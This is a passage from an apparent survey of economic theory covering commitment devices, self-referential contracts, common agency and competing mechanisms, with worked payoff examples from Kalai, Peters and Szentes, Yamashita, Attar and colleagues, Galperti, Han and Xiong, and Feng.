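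Kalai and colleagues obtain this outcome with a set of commitment devices. A table specifies in advance which actions follow from each pair of devices, so no pair can be contradictory. For example, the two sides in a divorce might choose between tough and flexible lawyers. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates if the other side's lawyer is also flexible and is aggressive otherwise. If the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma, both sides hiring flexible lawyers is an equilibrium.

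Price promises can work the same way if they refer to a rival's posted price. If two shops both post $500 and promise to charge $50 less than the other's posted price, both charge $450.

To share the gains in the fighting game, each player picks a random number between 0 and 1 and includes it in her device. The devices add the two numbers and drop the whole part of the sum. If the result is below ½, player 1 fights and player 2 relinquishes, and otherwise they do the reverse. As long as one player picks her number at random, the other cannot influence the odds. If the players' devices specify different plans, each carries out a fallback action, which here is to fight. A player who deviates therefore gets at most 2 instead of an expected 5.

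Kalai and colleagues prove that every finite two-player game has a set of commitment devices whose equilibrium payoffs include every pair that the players could reach with a joint lottery, as long as each gets at least her minmax payoff. Each player can also decline to commit and play the original game, in which case the other player's device cannot depend on the action she will take.

### A contract that refers to itself

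Kalai and colleagues chose their devices to make these outcomes possible. *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2012) instead allows every contract that a player can define in a finite text of a formal language rich enough to express statements of arithmetic. Each text has its own number, called its Gödel code, so a contract can be a rule that assigns actions to the codes of the other players' contracts.

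To cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a player needs a contract that cooperates only with a copy of itself. She can't simply write the contract's own number into it, because adding the number changes the text and therefore its number. Peters and Szentes (2009), in a draft of *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, solve the problem with a template that contains a blank:

*Take text number ___ and write that same number in its blank. If your rival's contract is the resulting text, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

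Suppose this template is text number 5,000. (The real number would be much larger.) The player writes 5,000 in the blank to get her contract:

*Take text number 5,000 and write that same number in its blank. If your rival's contract is the resulting text, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

To follow the instructions, she takes the template, which is text number 5,000, and writes 5,000 in its blank. The result is the contract itself. The contract therefore cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against everything else, even though it contains the template's number rather than its own.

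In symbols, let ⟨x⟩ be the text with number x, let ⟨x⟩(x) be the same text with x written in its blank, and let square brackets give a text's number. The template is

c_x(n) = cooperate if n = [⟨x⟩(x)], and defect otherwise,

where n is the number of the rival's contract. The player replaces x with [c_x], the template's own number. If both players offer this contract, both get 2, and a player who offers any other contract gets at most 1. Two players who need different contracts can use two templates, each with blanks for the numbers of both.

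This also solves the problem of infinite regress. A player who wants to reward a rival for rewarding her for rewarding him, and so on, can express the whole chain in one finite sentence.

Players in this model may also offer contracts that leave several actions open, then choose among those actions after seeing the other contracts. If everyone knows the payoffs and nobody randomises, a combination of actions is an equilibrium outcome if and only if each player gets at least her minmax payoff, counting only punishments without randomising. Peters and Szentes point out that Tennenholtz's theorem does not rule out equilibria with lower payoffs. In their own model, a player can always avoid such payoffs by leaving all her actions open and responding to what the others have committed to do.

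### Why tailored punishments do not help

A player's contract can respond differently to every possible deviation, which might seem to let the others push a deviator below her minmax payoff. Suppose players 1 and 2 each choose one of two actions, and player 1 gets 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. If player 2 could observe her action before choosing his own, he would always choose the other one and hold her to 0, which is below her minmax payoff.

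But player 1 can use the template method to write and offer a contract that commits her to whichever action player 2's contract selects in response to hers. Player 2's contract is a fixed rule, so it selects some action in response to her text. She takes the same action and gets 1.

Peters and Szentes prove a general version of this result. Whatever contracts the other players have offered, they have some fixed punishment against which a deviator can arrange to take any action she likes. They may therefore punish different players differently, but they gain nothing by tailoring the punishment to the deviator's contract.

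The proof depends on using definable contracts instead of computer programs. If programs could simulate each other, a punisher's program and a deviator's program might each run the other and never finish, leaving the game without an outcome. Definable contracts always determine an outcome, but it may be impossible to compute. For example, a contract could require cooperation if a certain statement of arithmetic is true, and no procedure can decide every such statement. A court might then be unable to enforce the contract. The contracts that Peters and Szentes use to support cooperation avoid this problem because a court only has to compare texts.

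When contracts compare texts, however, a player who rewords her contract without changing its effect triggers the punishment. No definable contract can avoid this in general by cooperating with every contract that has the same effect as the intended one, although Peters and Szentes write in their draft that one can. If such a contract existed, a rival could write a contract that did the opposite of the intended one if the first contract cooperated with it, and the same as the intended one if the first contract defected. In either case the first contract would respond wrongly. A contract can still accept any rewording whose equivalence has a formal proof.

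### Contracts that reveal private information

The folk theorem becomes weaker if the players have private information. In a game from the same draft, player 1 is equally likely to be of either type, and only she knows which. The payoffs of players 1 and 2 are:

| | Type 1, b₁ | Type 1, b₂ | Type 2, b₁ | Type 2, b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 | 2, −1 | 0, 4 |
| **a₂** | 0, 4 | 2, −1 | −1, 4 | 3, 3 |

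A mediator could ask player 1 for her type and assign a₁ and b₁ to type 1, and a₂ and b₂ to type 2. Both players would get 3, and player 1 would get only 2 if she lied. If player 2 refused to take part, he would get 2.5 on average in the original game.

Contracts cannot achieve the same outcome. For player 2's action to depend on player 1's type, her contract must reveal her type. Player 2 can then offer a contract that leaves both his actions open, read hers, and choose his action knowing her type. Whatever probabilities she uses to punish him, his best action gives him at least 19/6 (about 3.17), so he prefers to deviate.

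Other models restrict the available devices and yield a broader result. According to Françoise Forges's *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013), the equilibrium payoffs are all those that are feasible, give no type a reason to lie, and give each type at least what it can guarantee itself.

### Adding an agent

Szentes (2015), in *Contractible contracts in common agency problems*, extends definable contracts to principals and agents. The principals have no private information, so their contracts do not reveal any. With one agent, the game has three stages:

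1. The principals publish their contracts simultaneously. Each contract is a rule that uses the numbers of all the contracts and the agent's message to select a set of permitted actions.
2. The agent, who knows his type and has seen the contracts, sends a private message to each principal.
3. Each principal chooses an action from her permitted set.

Szentes proves that an assignment of actions to types can arise in equilibrium if and only if each principal gets at least her minmax value on average and the agent cannot gain by lying, even by reporting different types to different principals.

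To see why the different reports matter, suppose two principals both want to take action 1 for type 1 and action 2 for type 2, but the agent's payoff is 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. He gains nothing by telling both principals the same lie, but he can get 1 by claiming to be type 1 to one principal and type 2 to the other, so the principals cannot implement this assignment.

Szentes finds a principal's minmax value by supposing that the principal's rivals try to hurt her with ordinary contracts, which do not mention other contracts. The principal responds with her best ordinary contract, and everyone then plays the continuation equilibrium that is worst for her. If everyone knows the agent's type, her minmax value is the lowest payoff that her rivals' actions can impose when she responds optimally, and the agent's preferences do not affect which outcomes are possible.

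### How this differs from menus

Szentes calls his contracts "cross-referential menus". Once published, each contract gives the agent a menu whose contents may depend on what the rival principals have offered. With ordinary menus, a principal must put her punishment on the menu and rely on the agent to choose it only after a deviation.

Szentes illustrates his contracts with two firms that can produce slightly different goods at no cost. A consumer wants one unit and is equally likely to be of either type:

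| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of firm 1's good | $9 | $8.50 |
| Value of firm 2's good | $8.50 | $9 |

Prices are whole dollars from 0 to 10. If the firms simply post prices, neither charges more than $2 in equilibrium, because at any higher price a firm would gain by charging $1 less and winning both types of consumer. Adding higher prices to a menu makes no difference, since the consumer always picks the lowest one.

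With contracts that refer to each other, each firm can charge $9 to the type that prefers its good and $10 to the other if its rival has offered the intended contract. If the rival has offered anything else, the firm charges nothing. Each type buys the good it prefers for $9, and each firm expects to earn $4.50. A firm that deviates competes against a free product and earns nothing. A menu cannot include a price of zero as a threat, because the consumer would choose it even if nobody had deviated.

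Menus do work when the agent is willing to carry out the punishment. Szentes adds to the prisoner's dilemma an agent who gets 3 if both principals cooperate, 2 if both defect and 1 if their actions differ. If both principals let him choose between the two actions, he makes them both cooperate. If one offers only to defect, the agent makes the other defect too. But if he got more from different actions than from mutual defection, he would leave the other principal cooperating, and the threat would fail.

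The A, B, C game of Martimort and Stole shows how much larger the set of outcomes can be. If nobody randomises, neither principal chooses A in any equilibrium in menus. Suppose principal 1's menu includes A. Principal 2 can then offer only C, and the agent will combine the two because this gives him 10, which leaves principal 2 with 5. The only outcome with A from principal 1 that gives principal 2 this much leaves principal 1 with −1, so she would rather offer only C. With Szentes's contracts, each principal can commit to A if her rival offers the intended contract and to C otherwise. A deviator gets at most 0, so both choosing A and getting 1 is an equilibrium. The same is true of every other outcome in which neither principal gets less than 0, so seven of the nine possible outcomes are equilibria.

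The final stage of Szentes's game gives principals another option that menus lack. A principal can keep a choice for herself, which is useful if the agent would side with a deviator. In another of his examples, the payoffs of principal 1, principal 2 and the agent are:

| | Principal 2: a | Principal 2: b |
|---|---|---|
| **Principal 1: a** | 2, 2, 0 | 0, 3, 3 |
| **Principal 1: b** | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |

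Suppose both principals are meant to choose a. If principal 2 switches to b, principal 1 would like to respond with b, but if she lets the agent choose from the menu {a, b}, the agent will choose a. If she keeps the choice for herself, she will choose b, leaving principal 2 with 0. This threat is credible because carrying it out raises her own payoff from 0 to 1, and it doesn't require either contract to mention the other.

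Discretion can also eliminate equilibria in menus. If a principal decides what to do only after the agent has sent his messages, the agent can no longer exploit her commitment through his choice from her rival's menu. Han treats this as a general problem for models in which the agents' messages fully determine what each principal does.

### Too many equilibria

Contracts that refer to each other allow the principals to collude but do not force them to. In the example with two firms, such contracts can support any whole-dollar price from $0 to $9 in the same way, so the firms' combined profit can range from zero to the monopoly level. The theory shows which outcomes are possible, but predicting the price requires some further reason to expect one of them.

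The players face a similar problem, since they must all choose contracts that fit together. Kalai and colleagues compare them to a buyer and a seller who each pick a contract from a large stack in an estate agent's office. The sale goes through only if they sign the same one, which is unlikely unless they talk first. Kalai and colleagues also ask who would supply the commitment devices in practice. In *Commitment Design*, Xiong (2018) studies how to design these devices and proves that a suitable protocol can always achieve an efficient outcome.

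The punishments may also be hard to believe. A firm might not give its product away just because a rival had declined to join a cartel. Celik and Peters (2014), in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, study contracts that become void if the players disagree, after which everyone acts in their own interest. The two firms could still collude under a similar rule. If disagreement led both to charge $2, each would expect to earn $1, much less than the $4.50 from the agreement.

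Szentes finds that when sellers with identical products and costs compete for a buyer who can deal with only one of them, every equilibrium with ordinary contracts is efficient. If contracts can refer to each other, however, the sellers can achieve the monopoly outcome. He therefore recommends banning such references in markets of this kind.

The recommendation does not extend to every market. Suppose two firms produce different goods at no cost and serve different customers, each equally likely to value the good at $10 or $4. Each firm charges $10, and the customers with the lower value don't buy. With contracts that refer to each other, each firm could threaten to pay the other's customers to deal with it instead, unless the other sold at cost. Every customer would then buy, but Szentes considers contracts between unrelated firms like these unrealistic.

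Evidence on actual price promises is mixed. Szentes cites a 1991 study by James Hess and Eitan Gerstner, who found that prices became more coordinated after the supermarket chain Winn-Dixie promised to match its competitors' prices in North Carolina. But most studies of promises to beat a competitor's price find no reduction in competition. Szentes argues that both findings fit his theory, which allows collusion without predicting it. So neither finding is a strong test of the theory, especially since these promises usually refer only to posted prices, not a competitor's whole contract.

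## 2010–2025: settings in which menus are not enough

The proof of the menu theorem assumes a single agent, principals with no private information, and mechanisms in which the agent's messages determine what every principal does. Since 2010, economists have studied what happens when each assumption fails. Menus then cannot produce some equilibrium outcomes, so economists have looked for a larger class of offers that can.

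### Several agents

With several agents, the equilibrium they play may depend on how a principal presents the same options, as in the earlier example with the messages X and Y. Telling them which equilibrium to play brings back the infinite regress.

Yamashita (2010), in *Mechanism Games With Multiple Principals and Three or More Agents*, avoids the regress by having the agents advise the principal. In his recommendation mechanisms, each agent reports his type and names a direct mechanism, a rule that assigns an action to every combination of the agents' types. If all the agents, or all but one, name the same rule, the principal applies it to the reported types. Otherwise she takes some fixed action.

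Suppose two shops have no costs, and three customers each want one unit and value it at $10. The customers write to both shops before they decide where to buy. They have no private information, so a direct mechanism is just a price. Each shop promises to charge whatever price at least two customers name, or $9 if no two agree.

In one equilibrium, all three customers name $9 to both shops and choose a shop at random, so each shop expects to earn $13.50. A customer who names $0 instead has no effect, because the other two still agree on $9. If shop 2 drops this mechanism and posts a price of $8, hoping to sell to all three customers for $24, they all name $0 to shop 1 and get the product for free, so shop 2 earns nothing. With a single customer and a menu, as in Szentes's example with two firms, this threat would not work.

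The customers' votes reveal that shop 2 has cut its price, although nobody describes its offer. As with menus, the list of possible votes doesn't grow when a rival's mechanism becomes more elaborate. Yamashita's earlier draft shows that recommendation mechanisms can reproduce every equilibrium outcome of any game in contracts, as long as nobody randomises. At least three agents are necessary because, when only two agents disagree, the principal cannot tell which one has departed from the plan.

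The same reasoning leads to a folk theorem. Each principal has a threshold payoff, and an outcome can arise in an equilibrium without randomisation if and only if it is incentive compatible and gives every principal at least her threshold. The threshold is a minmax value like the one in Szentes's model, but calculated over all the mechanisms the principals can offer.

In the example, naming $9 never gets a customer a lower price than naming $0, and it gets him a higher one if exactly one of the others names $0. He is willing to name $9 only because he is certain that his vote won't matter. If customers avoided votes that could only hurt them, this equilibrium would disappear.

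The thresholds have also caused difficulties. Suppose two principals play the earlier matching game, in which principal 1 gets 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise. If she commits to an action, the agents can tell principal 2 to take the other one, which leaves her with 0. Szentes pointed out in 2009 that in such games a principal may do better by waiting to choose until the agents have sent their messages. As Han and Xiong explain, Peters later showed that this difference disappears if principals can randomise. Principal 1 can then guarantee herself an expected payoff of ½ by tossing a coin, and principal 2 can keep her from getting more by doing the same.

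A threshold may also depend on which mechanisms the principals can offer, so it is hard to calculate from the payoffs alone. Han solves this problem for agents whose payoffs are a sum of separate terms, one for each principal's action. In his model, the agents only have to report their types and which principal, if any, has deviated, and each principal follows the majority report. He lets a principal send a message to her own mechanism at the same time as the agents do. Under his standard of robustness, the thresholds depend only on direct mechanisms that the agents would answer truthfully.

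In Yamashita's model, every agent communicates with every principal. Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2021), in *Competing Mechanisms and Folk Theorems*, find this assumption hard to justify in markets where a buyer talks only to the seller he deals with. If a seller has only one customer, for example, there are no other buyers to outvote that customer. They give two examples in which each agent can join and send messages to at most one principal.

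In one game, a principal's equilibrium payoff is lower than the minmax payoff calculated from the players' actions, even though principals can randomise. The other resembles Myerson's game with two corporations, in that each agent always wants to join the same principal. Many feasible outcomes give the principals more than their minmax payoffs, but none is an equilibrium outcome, because agents who can each communicate with only one principal cannot organise the necessary punishments. The folk theorem therefore applies mainly where agents can communicate with principals they don't trade with.

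### Signals that only some agents see

In the mechanisms of Yamashita and of Epstein and Peters, a principal announces her rules to everyone and then receives the agents' messages. *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* (Attar, Campioni and colleagues, 2025) also lets her send each agent a private signal about how she will respond to those messages. Some auctioneers, for instance, have begun to reveal their reserve prices only to certain bidders. Such private disclosures can protect a principal from punishment and help principals coordinate.

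An example with two principals and three agents shows how they protect a principal. The state is L or H with equal probability. Agents 1 and 2 know the state, and agent 3 does not. Each principal also chooses L or H. The payoffs of principal 1, principal 2 and each agent depend on whether the principals' actions match the state:

| | Principal 2 matches the state | Principal 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
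| **Principal 1 matches the state** | −5, 5, 8 | −5, 5, 1 |
| **Principal 1 does not** | −6, 6, 4.5 | −6, 6, 4.5 |

Principal 2's payoff is 5 if principal 1 matches the state and 6 otherwise. Her own action affects only the agents.

Suppose principal 2 chooses L with probability 60 per cent and H otherwise, and tells nobody the result. Principal 1 can still hold principal 2 to 5 with a recommendation mechanism. The agents name a rule under which principal 1 chooses L if agents 1 and 2 both report L, and H otherwise. In state L, the agents expect 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.2 if principal 1 matches the state and 4.5 if she doesn't, so agents 1 and 2 report L. In state H, they expect 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 8 = 3.8 if she matches the state, so they would prefer her to choose L. But neither agent can change her choice by lying alone, so honest reports are still an equilibrium. Attar and colleagues show that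 principal 1 can hold principal 2 to 5 against any mechanism without private signals that principal 2 offers.

Now suppose principal 2 randomises as before but tells only agent 1 what she has chosen. To hold principal 2 to a payoff of 5, principal 1 must always match the state. But when the state is L and principal 2 has chosen H, agent 1 gets 1 if principal 1 matches the state and 4.5 if she doesn't. Because he knows principal 2's choice, he would use any influence he had to stop principal 1 from matching. Principal 1 must therefore choose L whenever agent 2 sends the message he normally sends in state L, whatever agent 1 says.

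This also lets agent 2 make principal 1 choose L in state H by sending the same message. Agent 3 cannot prevent this, since he doesn't know the state. Agent 2 doesn't know what principal 2 has chosen, so he expects 4.5 from lying and 3.8 from telling the truth, and he lies. Principal 2 then gets 6 in state H.

Therefore, no mechanism for principal 1 can hold principal 2's expected payoff down to 5. With these probabilities, principal 2 can guarantee herself an expected payoff of at least 5 1/7, and this minimum rises towards 5 1/6 as the probability of L falls towards one half. The result depends on agent 2 not knowing principal 2's choice. If both informed agents knew it, they could keep each other honest as before, and principal 1 could hold principal 2 to 5. The result doesn't change if principal 1's mechanism can refer directly to principal 2's, since principal 1 would still have to rely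 on agents 1 and 2 to learn the state.

In another example from the paper, private signals create an outcome that would be impossible without them. There are two agents, and only agent 2 knows the state, which is L with probability ¼ and H with probability ¾. Principal 2 chooses A or B. Principal 1 has four actions, and only one is right for each combination of the state and principal 2's action. Both principals get 10 if she chooses it and suffer a loss otherwise. The table shows the right action and what it gives agents 1 and 2:

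| | Principal 2 chooses A | Principal 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **State L** | c: 3 and 3 | d: 7.5 and 7.5 |
| **State H** | b: 3 and 9 | a: 7.5 and 5 |

Principal 1 has to learn the state from agent 2, who may lie. If agent 2 knows that principal 2 has chosen A, in state L he gets 3 by being honest and 5 by claiming that the state is H. If he knows that she has chosen B, in state H he gets 5 by being honest and 9 by claiming that the state is L. He has no reason to lie if he knows only that she chooses A with probability 2/3, because his expected payoff is then 4.5 in state L and 7⅔ in state H whether or not he lies.

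The principals therefore need the agents to tell principal 1 which action principal 2 has chosen, without the agents knowing it themselves. Principal 2 sends each agent a 1 or a 2. With probability 2/3 the two numbers are the same and she chooses A, and with probability 1/3 they differ and she chooses B. Each number on its own is equally likely to be 1 or 2, whichever action she has chosen. The agents report their numbers to principal 1, who compares them to learn principal 2's action. An agent who misreports his number only makes principal 1 choose the wrong action, which reduces agent 1's expected payoff, for example, from 4.5 to 2.5. Attar and colleagues compare the numbers to encryption keys.

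They prove that the principals cannot both get 10 in any equilibrium without private signals, however many messages the agents can send. Without these signals, the principals' actions could vary together only if the agents randomised over messages or the principals randomised over mechanisms that the agents could see. To keep agent 2 honest, the principals would have to let agent 1 determine both actions in state H. He would then always choose a and B, which would give him at least ¾ × 7.5 = 5.625 instead of 4.5.

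Epstein and Peters's universal mechanisms contain no private signals, so they cannot reproduce this outcome. Equilibria in universal mechanisms may also stop being equilibria once principals can send such signals, because a principal may then escape a punishment that would otherwise have deterred her from deviating.

Attar and colleagues therefore propose a new canonical game, in which every principal uses the same kind of mechanism:

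1. Each principal draws a number between 0 and 1 for every agent and shows it only to him. The numbers may be correlated.
2. Each agent reports to each principal his type and the numbers he has received from the other principals.
3. Each principal's action depends on the numbers she sent and the reports she received.

They prove a revelation principle for this game. Every equilibrium outcome of any game with private signals and sufficiently rich messages is also an outcome of the canonical game, in an equilibrium where the principals don't randomise over mechanisms and the agents report truthfully. A principal who randomised over mechanisms in the original game can instead use her numbers to tell the agents which mechanism applies. If an agent randomised over messages, each principal now draws a random number for him, and these numbers together determine his message. No principal can influence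 the odds on her own, as with the random numbers in the commitment devices of Kalai and colleagues.

Longer conversations make no difference. The principals could send signals and collect messages over many rounds, even infinitely many, and the set of equilibrium outcomes would stay the same. (The proof assumes a technical limit on how complicated the agents' strategies can be.)

The agents need to report truthfully only while every principal keeps to her equilibrium mechanism. After a principal deviates, they use their reports to encode the messages they would have sent in the original game. To check an equilibrium, an economist therefore still has to work out how the agents would punish each deviation, which is no easier in the canonical game than in the original.

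Private disclosures have no role when there is only one agent, since there are no other agents to keep uninformed. But Attar and colleagues note that even in common agency, principals can reach some outcomes only by gradually revealing information about their menus.

### Principals with private information

In many applications of common agency, the principals also know something that the agent does not. Each bidder in a menu auction, for instance, may know how much she values the objects for sale. In *Common Agency with Informed Principals* (2012, final version 2015), Galperti shows that menus are then not enough, because the agent can learn about a principal from how she presents her offer.

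A single informed principal can ignore what her offer reveals about her type. According to Myerson's inscrutability principle of 1983, all her types can offer the same mechanism without loss of generality. She can still make the outcome depend on her type by sending the mechanism a message. When she has rivals, however, what the agent learns from her offer may change what he chooses from their menus.

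In one of Galperti's examples, principal 1 is equally likely to be of type L or type H, and only she knows which. She chooses l or h. Principal 2 chooses l, m or h. The action l is right for type L, and h is right for type H. The payoffs of principal 1, principal 2 and the agent are:

| | Principal 2: right action | Principal 2: m | Principal 2: wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Principal 1: right action** | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 1, 0 |
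| **Principal 1: wrong action** | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 3 | 0, 1, 0 |

Suppose the agent is supposed to take the right action from both principals, so that everyone gets 1. Principal 2 would like to offer m instead, which could bring her 3. Principal 1 can deter her by offering both l and h, because an agent who can get m will combine it with the wrong action from principal 1, which gives the agent 3 and principal 2 nothing. But the agent has to know principal 1's type to tell which action is right.

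Menus cannot both deter principal 2 and reveal principal 1's type. If both types of principal 1 offer {l, h}, the agent learns nothing about her type and will sometimes take the wrong action. If type L offers only l, she reveals her type but can no longer punish principal 2. Even if type H still offers {l, h}, principal 2 can then expect ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5 from offering m. Principal 1 also cannot signal her type by adding a worthless action to her menu, as a principal did in one of Peters's examples, because she has only two actions.

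With other mechanisms, she can present the same two options in different ways. Type L assigns l to the agent's first message and h to his second, and type H does the opposite. The agent can take either action either way, but he can infer the type from the order. The proof of the menu theorem replaces mechanisms that have the same range with the same menu, which removes this information.

Like the A, B, C game, the example excludes lotteries. If principal 2 could use them, she could offer two lotteries, each giving m with probability just under one half, and l or h the rest of the time. The agent would choose the lottery with the right action and still take the right action from principal 1. Principal 2 would then earn almost 2 instead of 1, so the outcome would no longer be an equilibrium.

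When the agent makes all the final choices, Galperti's remedy is for each principal to offer a menu and also send the agent a private signal naming one of the principal's types. The signal need not be truthful, and it doesn't affect what the menu contains. In the example, both types of principal 1 would offer {l, h}, and each would name her own type. Galperti proves that menus with signals reproduce every equilibrium outcome of arbitrary mechanisms, provided that no type of principal randomises over her offers.

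Menus can also force a principal to reveal too much. In another of Galperti's examples, the agent can take a safe action from principal 2, which always gives him a payoff of 2, or one of two risky actions. One risky action gives him 3 if principal 1 chooses t and nothing if she chooses b, and the other does the reverse. Principal 1 has two equally likely types. If the agent takes the safe action, one type gets 7 by choosing t and the other gets 6 by choosing b. If he takes a risky action, neither type can get more than 3.

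An agent who doesn't know whether principal 1 will choose t or b expects only 1.5 from a risky action, so he takes the safe one. If principal 1 can only offer menus, her action can depend on her type only if at least one type offers a menu with a single action. The agent can then tell what he will get from her and picks the risky action that pays him 3. To keep him uncertain, she needs to offer the same mechanism whatever her type, and the mechanism must have her send a message of her own.

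For games in which principals have a say of this kind, Galperti replaces menus of contracts with lists of rules. Each rule assigns an action, or a lottery over actions, to every type the principal might report. The agent chooses a rule from each principal's list, and each principal reports her type without knowing which rule he has chosen. She can also restrict all the rules on her list to some of her types, which tells the agent that her type is one of these. Galperti shows that these lists reproduce all the equilibrium outcomes and that the principals can report truthfully. In his words, the principals become "agents of the agent", who uses the rules to find out what they know.

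### Principals who make the final choice

When there is only one principal, we can assume without loss of generality that the agent's message determines the principal's action, because the principal can write any later choice into her contract in advance. But when there are several, a principal may gain by waiting to see what her rivals have done.

Han and Xiong study this possibility in a model with three stages:

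1. Each principal offers a contract that assigns a set of actions to every message.
2. The agent, who knows his type and has seen all the contracts, sends a message to each principal.
3. Each principal chooses an action from the set that the agent's message has selected.

In their simplest example, there is no private information, and each of two principals chooses 0 or 1. The agent's payoff is the same as principal 1's. The table shows the principals' payoffs:

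| | Principal 2: 0 | Principal 2: 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Principal 1: 0** | 0, 0 | 8, −8 |
| **Principal 1: 1** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

It is efficient for both principals to choose 1, but this is not an equilibrium outcome in menus. Principal 2's menu would have to include 1. Principal 1 could then offer only 0, and the agent would take 1 from principal 2, because that gives him 8. If principal 2 keeps the choice between 0 and 1 for herself and can see what principal 1 has offered, she responds to this deviation by choosing 0. Principal 1 then gets nothing, so she prefers to commit to 1, and principal 2 also chooses 1. Han and Xiong say that allowing lotteries would not make this outcome possible with menus.

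Sometimes the principals also need to see each other's messages. In a second example, each principal chooses a number from 1 to 4, and the agent's type is 1 or 4. The principals get 8 each if they both choose the agent's type. Otherwise they get 1 each if the sum of their numbers is even and −1 each if it is odd. The agent gets 1 if principal 1 chooses 1 and principal 2 chooses 4, and 0 otherwise. With menus, each principal would have to offer both 1 and 4, and the agent would always take 1 from principal 1 and 4 from principal 2.

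Suppose each principal instead lets the agent select either {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and both principals see both messages. If he selects {1, 2} from both, both choose 1, and if he selects {3, 4} from both, both choose 4. If he selects {1, 2} from principal 1 and {3, 4} from principal 2, they choose 1 and 3, and each gets a payoff of 1. Neither wants to switch to the other number in her set, because the sum would then be odd. The agent gets nothing whatever he does, so he is willing to be honest. If the messages are private, so that each principal sees only her own, the agent can again obtain 1 from principal 1 and 4 from principal 2.

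Whether a principal gains from keeping a choice thus depends on what she learns before she makes it. Han and Xiong compare four cases:

| | Principals see all messages | Principals see only their own messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Principals see all contracts** | New outcomes are possible | New outcomes are possible |
| **Principals see only their own contracts** | New outcomes are possible | No new outcomes, but some old ones may fail |

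In the last case, a principal learns nothing about her rivals before she acts, so she could have delegated her choice to the agent from the start. The menu theorem still fails, because a principal can now deviate to a contract that leaves her a choice, and this may break an equilibrium in menus.

These differences matter for disclosure rules. Lobbyists in the United States and Canada must disclose their activities or campaign contributions, and critics of high drug prices want pharmaceutical contracts made public. In a model where the agent makes all the final choices, the equilibria are the same whether or not principals can see each other's contracts, because the principals have nothing left to decide. When principals keep some discretion, disclosure can change the outcome, but they may use what they learn to work together against the agent, as in the second example.

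Letting each principal offer a menu of menus does not fully restore the menu theorem, because it loses some outcomes of the original game. Under this scheme, the agent chooses a menu and the principal chooses an item from it. In the original game, two types of agent may send different messages that select the same set of actions, and the principal may then respond to them differently. If both types instead choose the same menu, she can no longer tell them apart.

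Han and Xiong therefore let the agent recommend an item from the menu he chooses. The principal doesn't have to follow the recommendation, but in equilibrium she wants to. Han and Xiong show that a menu of menus with recommendations can reproduce what any principal offers in equilibrium. To check that nobody gains by deviating, it is enough to consider simpler contracts, in which there is a single menu and the agent may recommend any item on it. One of the four cases, with private contracts and public messages, requires a few additional contracts.

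There are far more enlarged contracts than ordinary menus. With ten possible actions and no lotteries, there are 1,023 menus and 5,120 ways to pair a menu with a recommended item from it. An enlarged contract can offer the agent any selection of these pairs, so there are more than 10¹⁵⁴¹ such contracts.

A principal may also keep a choice because she cannot commit to it in advance. A lender, for example, can commit to an interest rate but may be unable to commit to how closely she will monitor the borrower. Helmut Bester and Roland Strausz showed in 2001 that even with one principal, the revelation principle has to change when she cannot commit to everything she does. Han and Xiong treat their three-stage model as a special case of this problem and find that their results carry over to common agency with imperfect commitment. Menus of menus with recommendations therefore also work when the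 principal makes the last decision because of the law or the nature of the action, rather than because of her own contract.

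## 2018–2026: working out which menus principals offer

The menu theorem does not help economists find the menus that principals will offer. Each principal's best menu depends on the menus her rivals offer. Recent work mainly handles this circularity either by solving each principal's problem separately and then checking that the solutions are consistent with each other, or by replacing all the principals with a single imaginary one.

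### One screening problem for each principal

Feng begins with principals who care only about their own contract and the agent's type. Principal i can then find her best menu in the same way as the earlier seller whose rival offered one unit for $6. Her rivals' menus determine the agent's indirect utility from each of her contracts δᵢ:

vᵢ(δᵢ, θ) = max V(δᵢ, δ₋ᵢ, θ),

where the maximum is over every combination of contracts δ₋ᵢ that the rivals' menus allow.

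Finding her best direct mechanism is now an ordinary screening problem, with vᵢ in place of the agent's original utility. Her menu consists of the contracts that the solution assigns to the agent's types. Under intrinsic agency, the economist adds the constraint that vᵢ is at least what the agent gets by rejecting every principal.

When types are continuous, economists usually solve such problems with a formula that uses the derivative of the agent's utility with respect to his type. But indirect utility has kinks here, because a slightly different type may choose a different contract from a rival principal. Feng shows that the formula still works. Indirect utility is the highest of several smooth curves, so its slope can only jump upwards at a kink.

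The result is still a fixed point, because writing down v₁ requires principal 2's menu, which solves a problem that depends on principal 1's menu. But an economist can now guess a direct mechanism for each principal and check each guess with standard methods.

### Menus that are optimal separately but not together

Solving every principal's problem does not guarantee an equilibrium, because the agent may be indifferent between contracts. A single principal can assume that the agent breaks ties in her favour, but two principals may need him to break the same tie in opposite ways.

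In Feng's example, two principals each choose x or y, and the agent is type 1 or type 2. Each principal gets 5 if she chooses x for type 1, 10 if she chooses y for type 2, and 0 otherwise. Type 1 gets 10 if the two actions differ and less if they match. Type 2 gets 10 if both actions are y and no more than 0 otherwise.

Suppose principal 2 offers both actions. Type 1 can then get 10 whichever action principal 1 gives him, by taking the other action from principal 2. He is therefore willing to report his type truthfully to principal 1, who gives x to type 1 and y to type 2. This is her favourite action for each type, so she cannot do better. The same reasoning applies to principal 2. But type 1 will not take x from both principals, because he prefers a different action from each.

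Suppose the agent is type 1 with probability 90 per cent. If both principals offer {x, y}, only one of them gets 5 from type 1. Together they expect 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 6.5, so at least one expects no more than 3.25. That principal could get 4.5 by offering only x, which type 1 would then have to take. The two menus are therefore not an equilibrium, however the agent breaks the tie. Feng shows that this holds whenever the probability of type 1 is above 4/5.

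Feng's argument rules out only this pair of menus, though Feng concludes that no equilibrium exists in this range. If both principals offer only x, each expects 4.5. A principal who also offered y would get nothing from type 1, who would switch to y, and at most 1 on average from type 2. Offering only x is therefore an equilibrium, and it also solves both screening problems.

Feng calls the missing requirement utility-preserving recombination. For each type, at least one of the combinations that are best for the agent must give every principal the payoff that her own solution assigned to that type. If the solutions pass this test, the corresponding menus are an equilibrium. They pass automatically in three cases:

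- The agent is never indifferent between different combinations of contracts on the menus.
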